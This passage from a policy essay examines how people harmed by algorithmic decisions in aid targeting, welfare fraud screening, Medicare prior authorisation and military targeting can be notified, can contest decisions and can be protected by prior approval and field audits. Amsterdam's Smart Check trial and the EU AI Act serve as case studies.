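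People who don't depend on benefits may also underestimate how much such errors matter to those who do. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 2,449 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept faster benefit decisions by AI if it wrongly rejected more claims. Claimants were about six points less willing than non-claimants on a 100-point scale. In Britain, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by about four points, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants that rejected claimants could seek redress made no measurable difference to their answers.

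## Can affected people be given a way to object or take part?

Officials admitted their mistake in the case of Bismillah Bee, the widow in Telangana whose family lost its food card. Most people who dispute a decision made by software don't get that far. Some proposals to help people in her position would give each person notice of a decision, an explanation and someone to appeal to. Others would give affected people a collective say in whether and how an organisation uses a system.

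### Telling people that a list exists

People can only object to a decision they know about. If the aid agency sent every household a text message about its ranking, the message meant for the drought-stricken family would go to the cousin in town. The agency would do better to announce at markets, wells and places of worship that it has drawn up a list from phone records and roof images, and that anyone can ask about it at a desk in the nearest village. Staff there could look up a household, read out the phone number the software had linked to it and write down any complaint. The family would not need to own a phone or be able to read.

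If 2,000 of the 30,000 unpaid households came to such a desk and each visit took 15 minutes, the work would take 500 hours, or about two weeks for six people. The drought-stricken family's problem would become clear as soon as someone read out the number.

In the 1990s, the MKSS, a workers' organisation in Rajasthan, India, began reading official payment records aloud at village meetings, where labourers heard their names listed with wages they had never received. A 2005 law made such "social audits" part of India's national rural jobs programme. Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen later studied audits in Andhra Pradesh and found that they exposed many irregularities but did little to deter them. Villagers could find the errors but still relied on officials to act. Reading out a list of people who are about to receive money can also expose them to theft or pressure, a risk that a private conversation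 avoids.

In the United States, due process and many federal benefits laws already require notice and a chance to be heard, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out. These protections mostly help people who receive a benefit or have applied for one.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets some people demand an explanation of a decision that affects them. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

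Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to fully automated decisions, so a caseworker's signature does not cancel the right.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the person has to ask for an explanation, and its usefulness depends on the detail. Someone whose income was estimated from a relative's phone would need to be told which phone number was used, not just that her estimated income was above the limit. Article 86 also doesn't entitle her to a different decision, so she would need another law for that. The right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

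It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) had told consumers that Article 86 would apply from that day. The amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted in June did not change Article 86, but they postponed other rules to December 2027, including those that classify the listed systems as high-risk. A claimant may therefore have a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems while no system legally counts as high-risk.

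### The right to contest a decision

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue that the United States should let individuals contest significant decisions by AI, in addition to regulating whole systems. American proposals had focused on measures like audits and impact assessments, which can improve a system's average performance without showing whether its decision about a particular person was right.

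Kaminski and Urban sort existing procedures by how much the law fixes in advance and whether it protects only the process or also the result. The Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit card charges in the US, sets deadlines for the customer's complaint and the card company's answer. It also defines a billing error, so a customer who proves one can insist on a correction. US online copyright law prescribes a series of notices and counter-notices but does not make the website decide who is right. The GDPR's right to contest leaves most of the details to regulators and courts.

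A complaint procedure alone would not guarantee the drought-stricken family a payment. The agency could hear the family's complaint promptly, correct the phone number and still pay nothing because the money had gone to the first 10,000 households. To guarantee payment after a successful complaint, the agency would have to hold back part of the budget. Holding back 5% would let it pay 500 such households but reduce the initial list to 9,500.

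Designers can also prepare for challenges when they build a system. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research on this and drew out five features:

- safeguards that limit what the system can do alone
- ways for people to correct a decision or add information
- explanations of how the system behaves and why
- human review on request
- tools that let affected people or outside groups scrutinise the system

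One suggested safeguard is to run every decision through a second system outside the organisation's control and send disagreements to a person. For the aid list, this would help only if the second system used different data, such as a livestock survey. Outside scrutiny looks more promising for people who have never heard of the system, because a local charity could test the list on their behalf.

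Alfrink and colleagues also cite Sarra's argument that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person and the affected person can exchange arguments about the case. They built their framework from other people's proposals and leave testing it to future work.

### Appeals against Medicare denials

People seldom appeal, even when they have notice, a right of appeal and expert help. Medicare Advantage's private insurance plans cover about 33 million older and disabled Americans, nearly all of whom need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. Insurers sometimes use AI to review these requests, but the published figures do not separate those cases.

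Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, the latest year with data, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

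The appealed cases are not a random sample, so the success rate of about 80% doesn't show that 80% of all the denials, or 3.3 million, were wrong. Of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 115 and won 93. If every appeal was decided correctly, the insurers made between 93 and 978 mistakes per 1,000 denials, depending on how many of the 885 unappealed denials were also wrong. The total would be about 182 if a tenth of them were wrong, and 624 if 60% were.

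The unappealed denials may well contain a smaller share of mistakes, since doctors have more reason to appeal when the case is strong. KFF also notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the right documents. But patients who are very ill, discouraged or poorly informed may have strong cases and never appeal.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires advance approval for far fewer services. Its figures show that results can vary widely even within one programme.

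| Programme and service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |

Appeals about equipment were rare and usually succeeded, while appeals about ambulances were common and usually failed. This pattern would make sense if people appealed only their strongest cases when appealing was hard, but it didn't hold for hospital care, where appeals were also fairly rare and failed most often of all. To find out how many unappealed denials were wrong, an insurer would have to review a random sample of them again.

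Each Medicare patient has a doctor who ordered the treatment, hears of the refusal and can argue against it. The drought-stricken family has no such advocate, so an aid agency would have even less reason to be reassured by receiving few complaints from households below the line.

### Society and community in the loop

Appeals deal with one decision at a time and mostly leave the system's purpose unchanged. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) addresses the purpose itself. Rahwan thinks a human in the loop suits systems whose goal everyone shares, such as an autopilot monitored by a pilot. When a system affects groups with competing interests, society also has to agree on which values to trade off, who benefits and who is harmed. His proposal, which he sums up as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract, would settle questions such as how driverless cars should divide risk between passengers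 and pedestrians, and how many bystanders, if any, an autonomous weapon may harm.

Rahwan draws a comparison with ordinary government, in which citizens express their expectations through elections, opinion polls, civil society groups and the press, and can replace the people in charge. Both invented families are largely outside this arrangement. The drought-stricken family can't vote out a foreign aid agency. The army's own citizens might agree on an acceptable number of civilian deaths, but the family beside the warehouse belongs to a different society and would have had no part in the contract.

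Even within one country, an average can hide the views of the people with the most at stake. Dong and colleagues' survey on benefit decisions found that American participants would, on average, accept a loss of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved, and British participants about 5 points. Claimants were less willing to make this trade, but they made up only about a fifth of the American sample. The overall average on the 100-point willingness scale was therefore about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'.

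British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers fairly accurately, but non-claimants were less accurate about claimants. Non-claimants who had received other benefits, or who knew claimants, did no better than other non-claimants. This is a good reason to ask claimants directly rather than rely on sympathetic outsiders. The differences were modest, though, and a survey of hypothetical choices can't show what claimants would decide after studying a real system.

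In *Community-in-the-loop*, McElhinney wants people affected by a crisis to help design, deploy and oversee AI systems, and to know when AI materially influences decisions about them. She objects that a human in the loop "could simply be a technical advisor at headquarters". McElhinney directs the CDAC Network, which works on communication between aid organisations and people in crises. Refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp gave early guidance on the network's SAFE AI Framework, a set of tools for aid organisations. By her account, they challenged assumptions about neutrality and about who bears the consequences when systems fail. Advising on a framework still gives people less control than deciding how a particular system allocates food. McElhinney also warns against using AI to reanalyse old surveys and complaints instead of talking to people, because this can create a false sense of participation.

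Ragnet (2024), in *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems*, goes further and proposes local committees with the power to change or reject a system. She describes Uganda's Bidi Bidi refugee settlement, where some people went without food assistance because a biometric system could not read fingerprints worn by age or manual labour. Residents could probably have predicted this. Some object that emergencies leave no time for consultation, but Ragnet replies that a system which ignores local conditions can harm the people it is supposed to help. This is true, but she gives no example of a committee with such powers. Togo also had little time to set one up in 2020. An agency that works in a drought-prone district could appoint its committee before the next drought.

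A group could also bring a challenge on behalf of members who don't know they have a case. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, propose treating affected groups as rights holders, including forms of a group right to contest AI systems. In the earlier example of herders whose poverty the software underestimates, an association could dispute the estimate for all of them, without each family having to find out its own score.

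### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam asked a group that included representatives of welfare claimants about an algorithm called Smart Check, and the group advised the city to stop using it. The city had spent three years developing the software to choose which applications for social assistance to investigate more closely before deciding on them. The Dutch Algorithm Register describes a model that used 15 pieces of data to label applications as worth investigating or not, after which an employee checked the result.

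At the end of 2021 the developers presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. They explained the data, the variables and their tests for bias, and answered questions. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the Participation Council recommended ending the project in March 2022. It argued that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that the software used too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

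The developers removed variables that might lead to discrimination and ran a pilot from April to August 2023. The city's evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but could not determine whether it discriminated. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained the city's data and found that biases remained in the pilot, including against women, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

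In November 2023 an outside expert, Hans de Zwart, recommended stopping, and the alderman in charge did so because he could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

The Participation Council's advice changed the variables, but its members had asked the city to end the project, and the developers treated this request as a list of faults to fix. The project ended 20 months later, after an elected politician had reached a similar view. Openresearch.amsterdam's claim that citizen participation played a crucial role is therefore only partly right. The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

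### Objections to participation

Critics suspect that many consultations are for show. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about three American cases, including the Allegheny child welfare tool. They argue that agencies record participation in forms that are easy to administer, such as attendance counts and coded comments, and in doing so filter out the demands that would restrict them most, especially the demand not to use a system at all. Allegheny County reported six meetings about its project. The participants named in its evaluation included agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but none of the 22 documents shows that families scored by the tool took part.

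A document may omit what people said at a meeting, and Pandey and Saxena chose their cases to illustrate different forms of the problem. Amsterdam is a partial exception because the city published the advice to stop. But it also fits their argument, because the developers acted on the part of the advice they could turn into a design change.

Consultation would have more force if the law required it before a project could go ahead. In Oakland, California, the city council can approve new surveillance technology only after considering a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission has no veto, but the police must consult it before buying. In Detroit, the police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and the city renewed it in 2020 despite years of organised opposition.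 A 2021 ordinance now requires a hearing and a vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

Taking part also takes time, and the people these systems affect often have little to spare. Oakland's commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it had requested. Tawana Petty, who campaigned against Detroit's system for years, said she was "beyond exhausted". Organisations can reduce the burden by paying participants, giving them staff and holding meetings where people already gather. One person's challenge can also help others, since it may uncover a systemic error, as Lawfare notes. For instance, if the aid agency learned about the cousin's phone number, it could search for other rural households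 whose only phone was usually in town.

Committee members may not represent the people most at risk. A village committee could be made up of shopkeepers and landowners who overlook the herders or favour their own relatives. Neighbours may also misjudge who is poor. In the Bangladesh study, their nominations identified poor households less accurately than phone data did. An agency can reserve seats for groups that its data covers badly, choose some members by lot and compare the committee's judgements with a household survey. It could also ask the committee to set priorities and look for errors, and use whichever method performs best in tests for the ranking.

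Openness can help people evade the rules. If Jordanians know that an old car raises their estimated income, some may register it in a relative's name. In an experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how an algorithm classified their phone use. When people learned the rule, they changed their phone use to earn more. An algorithm that anticipated these changes performed better. But much of what a family needs to know is hard to exploit. The agency can tell the family that a list exists, which phone number is on file and where to complain, without revealing how much each feature counts.

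### Warnings and protected sites in war

An army has much stronger reasons for secrecy, since a fighter who learned he was on a target list would hide. A civilian on the same list by mistake can't appeal before the strike because nobody tells him, and he may not be alive to appeal afterwards. The closest substitutes for an appeal are warnings before an attack and registers of places an army should not hit.

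The BBC reported that on 19 October 2023, a caller who said he was from Israeli intelligence phoned Mahmoud Shaheen, a dentist in the Gazan town of al-Zahra, and told him to clear the surrounding apartment blocks before they were bombed. Shaheen pleaded with him, but the caller said the order came from people above them both. Shaheen helped his neighbours leave before aircraft destroyed the blocks. The call probably saved many lives, but neither man had the power to reconsider the target.

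Other warnings have worked less well. Israel has sometimes dropped a small munition on a roof to make residents leave before a larger strike. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2009 that this was not an effective warning and was itself a form of attack on the people inside. A UN commission that studied the 2014 war in Gaza described cases in which residents had not understood that the first impact was a warning or had too little time to get out. In December 2023 the Israeli military published a map that divided Gaza into hundreds of numbered blocks, to tell people which ones to leave. People had to open the map online through a QR code, and many had no internet or electricity.

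Warnings are also more useful when an army wants to destroy a building, such as a warehouse, because everyone can leave first, including the family next door. But an army cannot warn the family of a man it wants to kill at home without warning him too.

Hospitals, aid organisations and others can send their coordinates to the armed forces, which may add them to a no-strike list. Médecins Sans Frontières did this for its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, before an American gunship attacked it on 3 October 2015 and killed 42 people. According to the US military, the crew took off without the no-strike list loaded in the aircraft's systems and mistook the hospital for another building. The organisation phoned an American headquarters about 12 minutes into the attack, but officers there took another 17 minutes to realise what was happening, and the gunship had stopped firing by then.

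In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, which had coordinated its convoy's movements with the Israeli military. Both organisations had the right information and a channel for reporting it, but the military's inquiry found that important details had not reached the officers who ordered the strikes.

In Syria, the danger was that an attacker might not want to spare the sites. A UN board of inquiry reported in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably attacked several sites in the north-west whose coordinates the UN had shared to protect them. Some medical workers came to fear that sharing a hospital's location made it a target.

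These cases can't show how often notification works, because the public seldom hears about it when an officer finds a hospital on a no-strike list and cancels an attack, while a bombed hospital makes the news. Notification probably prevents many strikes that go uncounted, at least where the army intends to obey the law.

But registers mainly cover institutions and aid convoys, so they offer little to a family in a house beside a warehouse. People also have to realise that a site needs reporting, and the staff at the school in Minab had no reason to think theirs did.

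## What can be required before such a system is used?

An organisation chooses the software, the data and the cut-off before any family can appeal. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes a "practical" decision-maker, such as a caseworker who settles individual cases, from a "strategic" one, such as a politician or regulator who sets the terms on which an agency uses a system. The programme officer is a practical decision-maker who can refuse to sign the aid list, but only her director can pay for a household survey or stop using phone records. Some proposals and laws therefore set conditions that the director must meet before the first list exists.

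### Green's two steps

Green, who surveyed rules on human review, wants governments to stop relying on those rules as the main safeguard and use institutional oversight instead. An agency would first publish a written case for using an algorithm. The public or an elected body would then examine that case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with their approval.

One of the two questions the written case has to answer is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. By "trustworthy" he means that rigorous tests show it predicts accurately and fairly, and that its code, training data and development are open to inspection.

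| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |

Ranking households by poverty is mostly prediction, so it probably belongs in the left-hand column. Deciding whether to bomb a warehouse means weighing military advantage against the lives of the family next door, so it belongs in the right-hand column. By Green's reasoning, an army should not use an unproven targeting system even if an officer approves every strike.

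Green would also presume that human review of a particular algorithm does not work until the agency shows that it does. Developers would test the algorithm in a laboratory with laypeople, and then with the caseworkers or judges who would use it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if people proved able to oversee it and their decisions improved. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the reviewers later.

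Laboratory tests can mislead, though. Allegheny's call workers had heard what the caller said, so an experiment that left out the call might have underrated them. An aid agency could overrate its programme officer if it tested her only on households that the software had selected, because she might do well without ever seeing a family like the one at rank 13,200. A fair test would include households below the cut-off and give her only the evidence she would normally have.

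Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must publish a report on the uses and effects of any new surveillance technology, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent. State and federal agencies could use "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Notice and comment is weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision.

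Neither procedure would give the two families much say, because they have no vote in the matter. An army also won't publish the details of its targeting software, although a parliamentary committee could examine the software in private.

Green also argues that if leaders adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it, they should not be allowed to blame the staff when it fails.

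### Three existing instruments

None of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test its reviewers or get public approval before using an algorithm. Three existing instruments contain other parts of his proposal.

| Instrument | What the organisation must establish | Who must approve the system | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it | Nobody, but the organisation notifies an authority | A summary, for public bodies |
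| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | A risk level, which determines the safeguards | Senior officials or ministers, at the two highest levels | Yes |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use | The government itself | Not required |

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most listed high-risk systems. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, they must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and their arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Having to name the affected groups could help people who never use the system, because an agency might then think of the herders before its software ranked anyone.

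The agency only has to describe its human oversight, without showing that it works. It must send the results of its assessment to a market surveillance authority but does not need permission to use the system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that public bodies must publish the assessment when they register the system, though the Act's annex requires only a summary of the findings.

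It is too early to know whether Article 27 stops bad systems, because the duties for listed systems do not start until December 2027. During this year's amendments, some companies wanted to drop the assessment. The requirement stayed, but organisations may refer to the data protection impact assessment they already carry out under the GDPR. ECNL, a civil society group, had recommended such cross-references, but its *AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that data protection assessments are not published and do not cover all fundamental rights. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the cross-reference could become a shortcut.

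Experience with data protection assessments gives some grounds for that worry. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners. Several said organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought, when the project is already harder to change. Eleven said they rarely or never involved the people whose data was at stake, while five said they did. One warned that if the first question is whether a project uses personal data, staff can answer no and avoid the full assessment. The interviews don't show how often an assessment changed a project.

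Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems since 2020. Officials fill in a questionnaire that scores the system's risk and places it at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. If a department scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards, 15% is deducted from the system's risk score. A system with a raw score of 55% can therefore drop from the third level to the second, where it may decide without a person.

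By 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had counted about 300 federal uses of AI in Canada, and the government had published roughly 20 assessments. Many of those uses probably did not need an assessment, because they made no decisions about people. It is unclear whether the assessment has ever led a department to drop a system, since there might be no public record of an abandoned project.

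Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. This wording is broader than the term "weapon system" in the Pentagon's directive, so it could cover software that nominates targets, but states have not agreed that it does. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

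Article 36 reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. They could ask how often the targeting system mistakes civilians for fighters, but they would never see the file on the warehouse. Governments rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many have stopped or changed a weapon. One that did become public, a 1988 US Army review, concluded that using lasers against soldiers would be lawful even if it blinded them. In 1995 states agreed to a treaty banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. A legal review applies existing law, so it can't stop a weapon that no rule yet forbids.

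The evidence of courts stopping systems is clearer. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts. But the government had already used SyRI in several cities.

### Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, the welfare algorithm that its Participation Council wanted to stop, more thoroughly than any of these instruments requires. Caseworkers screen every application for social assistance and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from a city official showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart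 Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people but find more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that makes it easier to see how each input affects a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality, and variables such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city also assessed the system's effects on human rights and planned to train staff to resist automation bias.

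To test for bias, Amsterdam had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
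| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

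The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

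The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the opposite for applications that had not needed investigation. This removed most of the gap between the two groups but made the model less fair to full-time parents. In internal tests, the model identified applications worth investigating 20% more accurately than caseworkers did.

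These gains disappeared when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The training data probably caused some of the extra investigations. More than half of its past cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of sound applications. If 500 of 1,000 applications are sound, it wrongly flags 100 people, but if 930 are sound, it wrongly flags 186. Raising the score needed for a flag would have reduced the number of investigations. However, the mismatch between these two rates doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

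This account is less favourable than the city's evaluation, which Openresearch.amsterdam summarises, but more convincing because it includes results that the city calculated separately for each group. The comparison with caseworkers is still uncertain because Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

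The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but the alderman ended the project, saying he would have found enormous bias very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, together less than a quarter of the savings it had expected in a single year. That seems a reasonable price for discovering that the model didn't work. But people whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot had to go through real investigations.

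The approvals and the tests on old data had all supported going ahead, so an agency that relied on these alone would have adopted the system. This is a good reason to require a live trial alongside human screening, with a stopping rule agreed in advance. For an army, the nearest equivalent is to check the software's nominations without acting on them.

Approval could also expire. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause, under which a public body would evaluate a system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing.

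### Software that may grant but not refuse

Hans de Zwart, the outside expert who advised Amsterdam to stop, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Its mistakes would do less harm, since the city would only contact someone who did not qualify. Asymmetric rules, which let software grant a request or refer it to a person but not refuse it, are also based on the fact that some mistakes do less harm than others.

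Amsterdam has used such a rule since July 2025 for requests for relief from local taxes. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* (2025), the software gives advice only when it rates a request as very likely to qualify. If the official follows the advice, the applicant does not have to send more documents. Officials assess all other requests in the normal way. The city accepts the small cost of sometimes granting relief by mistake.

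Officials might come to treat the absence of advice as a bad sign. The city partly guards against this by sometimes withholding favourable advice, so a request without advice may still be strong. The city uses the outcomes of these cases to keep staff alert and to retrain the software.

California law sets a similar rule for health insurers that the state regulates. Since January 2025, they may not let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make those decisions, although software can still approve a request. The law gives patients little protection if the clinician signs refusals without reading them.

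A city can grant one more request for tax relief without refusing another, but the aid agency has only 10,000 payments. If its software awards all of them, 30,000 households get nothing, even though the software has not refused anyone.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes an aid system that has this problem. Under its governing rule, the software builds a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". It also plans how to spend a fixed budget by estimating how much need each possible aid package would meet per dollar, then choosing the best options until the money runs out. A household too far down the queue gets nothing unless a person intervenes.

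The order of the queue can also put some households at a disadvantage. Nowak's measure gives the same credit for meeting the same proportion of a household's needs, whatever its size. Meeting the needs of eight adults costs a little over three times as much as meeting those of two, so large families tend to fall behind, as Nowak acknowledges. The reviewer can change the weights, but the system has so far been trained only on synthetic data.

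When resources are fixed, the agency has to leave some for people to allocate. Suppose the software grants only the first 6,000 payments, and staff visit the next 8,000 households before awarding the other 4,000. At an hour per visit, 20 people would need ten weeks. They would reach the family at rank 13,200 and could correct its record, but they would miss an equally poor family at rank 25,000, so they would also need to visit a random sample of households ranked below 14,000.

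For an army, the harmful output is the nomination of a target, so an equivalent rule would let software remove a building from the target list or send it back for review, but not add one. Under this rule, the software could have flagged the old label on the school in Minab but could not have nominated the warehouse.

### Should governments prohibit some uses?

Better testing does not address objections to a system's purpose. Green notes that critics of facial recognition and predictive policing think these tools would be unjust even if they became more accurate. In their view, effective human review could make matters worse by making the tools harder to oppose. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it to prohibit several uses, including predictive policing. The Commission's proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities,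 but classed most of the uses on the organisations' list as high-risk instead of banning them.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a model that learned from experience without meaningful human oversight, creating a "discriminatory loop" in which it flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. A ban on using nationality as a risk factor would have removed one cause of this. But Smart Check treated people differently by nationality even though it did not use nationality as a factor. De Zwart objects more broadly, doubting that a city may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

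In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Such a ban would probably not apply to a system like Lavender, which produces a list of suspects, because an officer approves each target.

A common objection to proposed bans is that they can leave a worse manual process in place. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, the city returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In Togo, the older ways of choosing recipients missed more poor people than selection by phone data did. Nowak cites a review of 42 anti-poverty programmes in 25 countries, all of which missed at least 44% of the people they aimed to reach. He also argues that nobody could set priorities by hand on the scale required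 after official development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025.

Green answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform the old process, ideally after asking the public which changes to explore. He is right that reform remains possible after a ban, but Amsterdam's delayed report suggests that cancelling the software doesn't prompt it. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council had always said the manual process was discriminatory.

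The case for keeping the software is strongest when someone has to make the choice anyway. If the aid agency stops using phone data, it still has to rank the households by another method, which may be worse. This argument doesn't apply to Lavender if the Israeli officers' account is correct, because without the software the army would have had a much shorter list of people to kill.

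## Who can find and repair the harm afterwards?

Neither of the two invented families is likely to file a complaint, so an organisation will learn what happened to them only if someone investigates. An aid agency can do this by visiting people, and an army can do it by tracing the people its strikes have hurt.

### Visiting people who were left off the list

In field verification, staff visit a random sample of households and compare their living conditions with the system's decisions. The sample has to include households the system passed over, because visits to recipients alone can't reveal exclusion errors.

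Statisticians use a standard formula to work out how many visits are enough:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of visits, p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose the aid agency expects that about 10% of the 30,000 households it did not pay should have been paid, and wants to know the true rate to within 3 percentage points. Then n = 3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 384.2, so the agency needs 385 visits. At an hour per visit, 20 people could do this in about half a week, plus travel.

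The number of visits needed would be almost the same for 300,000 households, but halving the margin of error to 1.5 points would take four times as many, or 1,537.

If the visitors find 39 wrongly excluded households among the 385, the agency can estimate that it wrongly left out between 2,100 and 3,900 households, but it still won't know who most of them are. The drought-stricken family has a 1.3% chance of receiving a visit. For the survey to help that family, the agency has to work out why the 39 errors happened and then search its records for other households with the same problem.

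The formula also assumes that staff choose each household independently. In practice they usually visit several in each village to save travel, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the agency may need about twice as many visits. It also needs extra visits to measure error rates in small groups. If a tenth of the households are herders, the sample will contain only about 38 of them, and an estimated error rate of 40% would have a margin of about 15 points either way. The agency should not draw its sample from the phone records it wants to check, because families without phones would be missing from the sample too.

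In Lebanon, United Nations agencies ranked Syrian refugee families for cash and food aid using a formula based on registration records. In *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues (2021) describe how they built the formula and then tested it on a new random sample of households. The agencies also regularly surveyed thousands of refugee households, whether or not they received aid. But the surveyors chose households from the UN's register, and in 2015 Lebanon's government had told the UN to stop registering Syrians. Families who arrived later could be missing from both the aid list and the survey.

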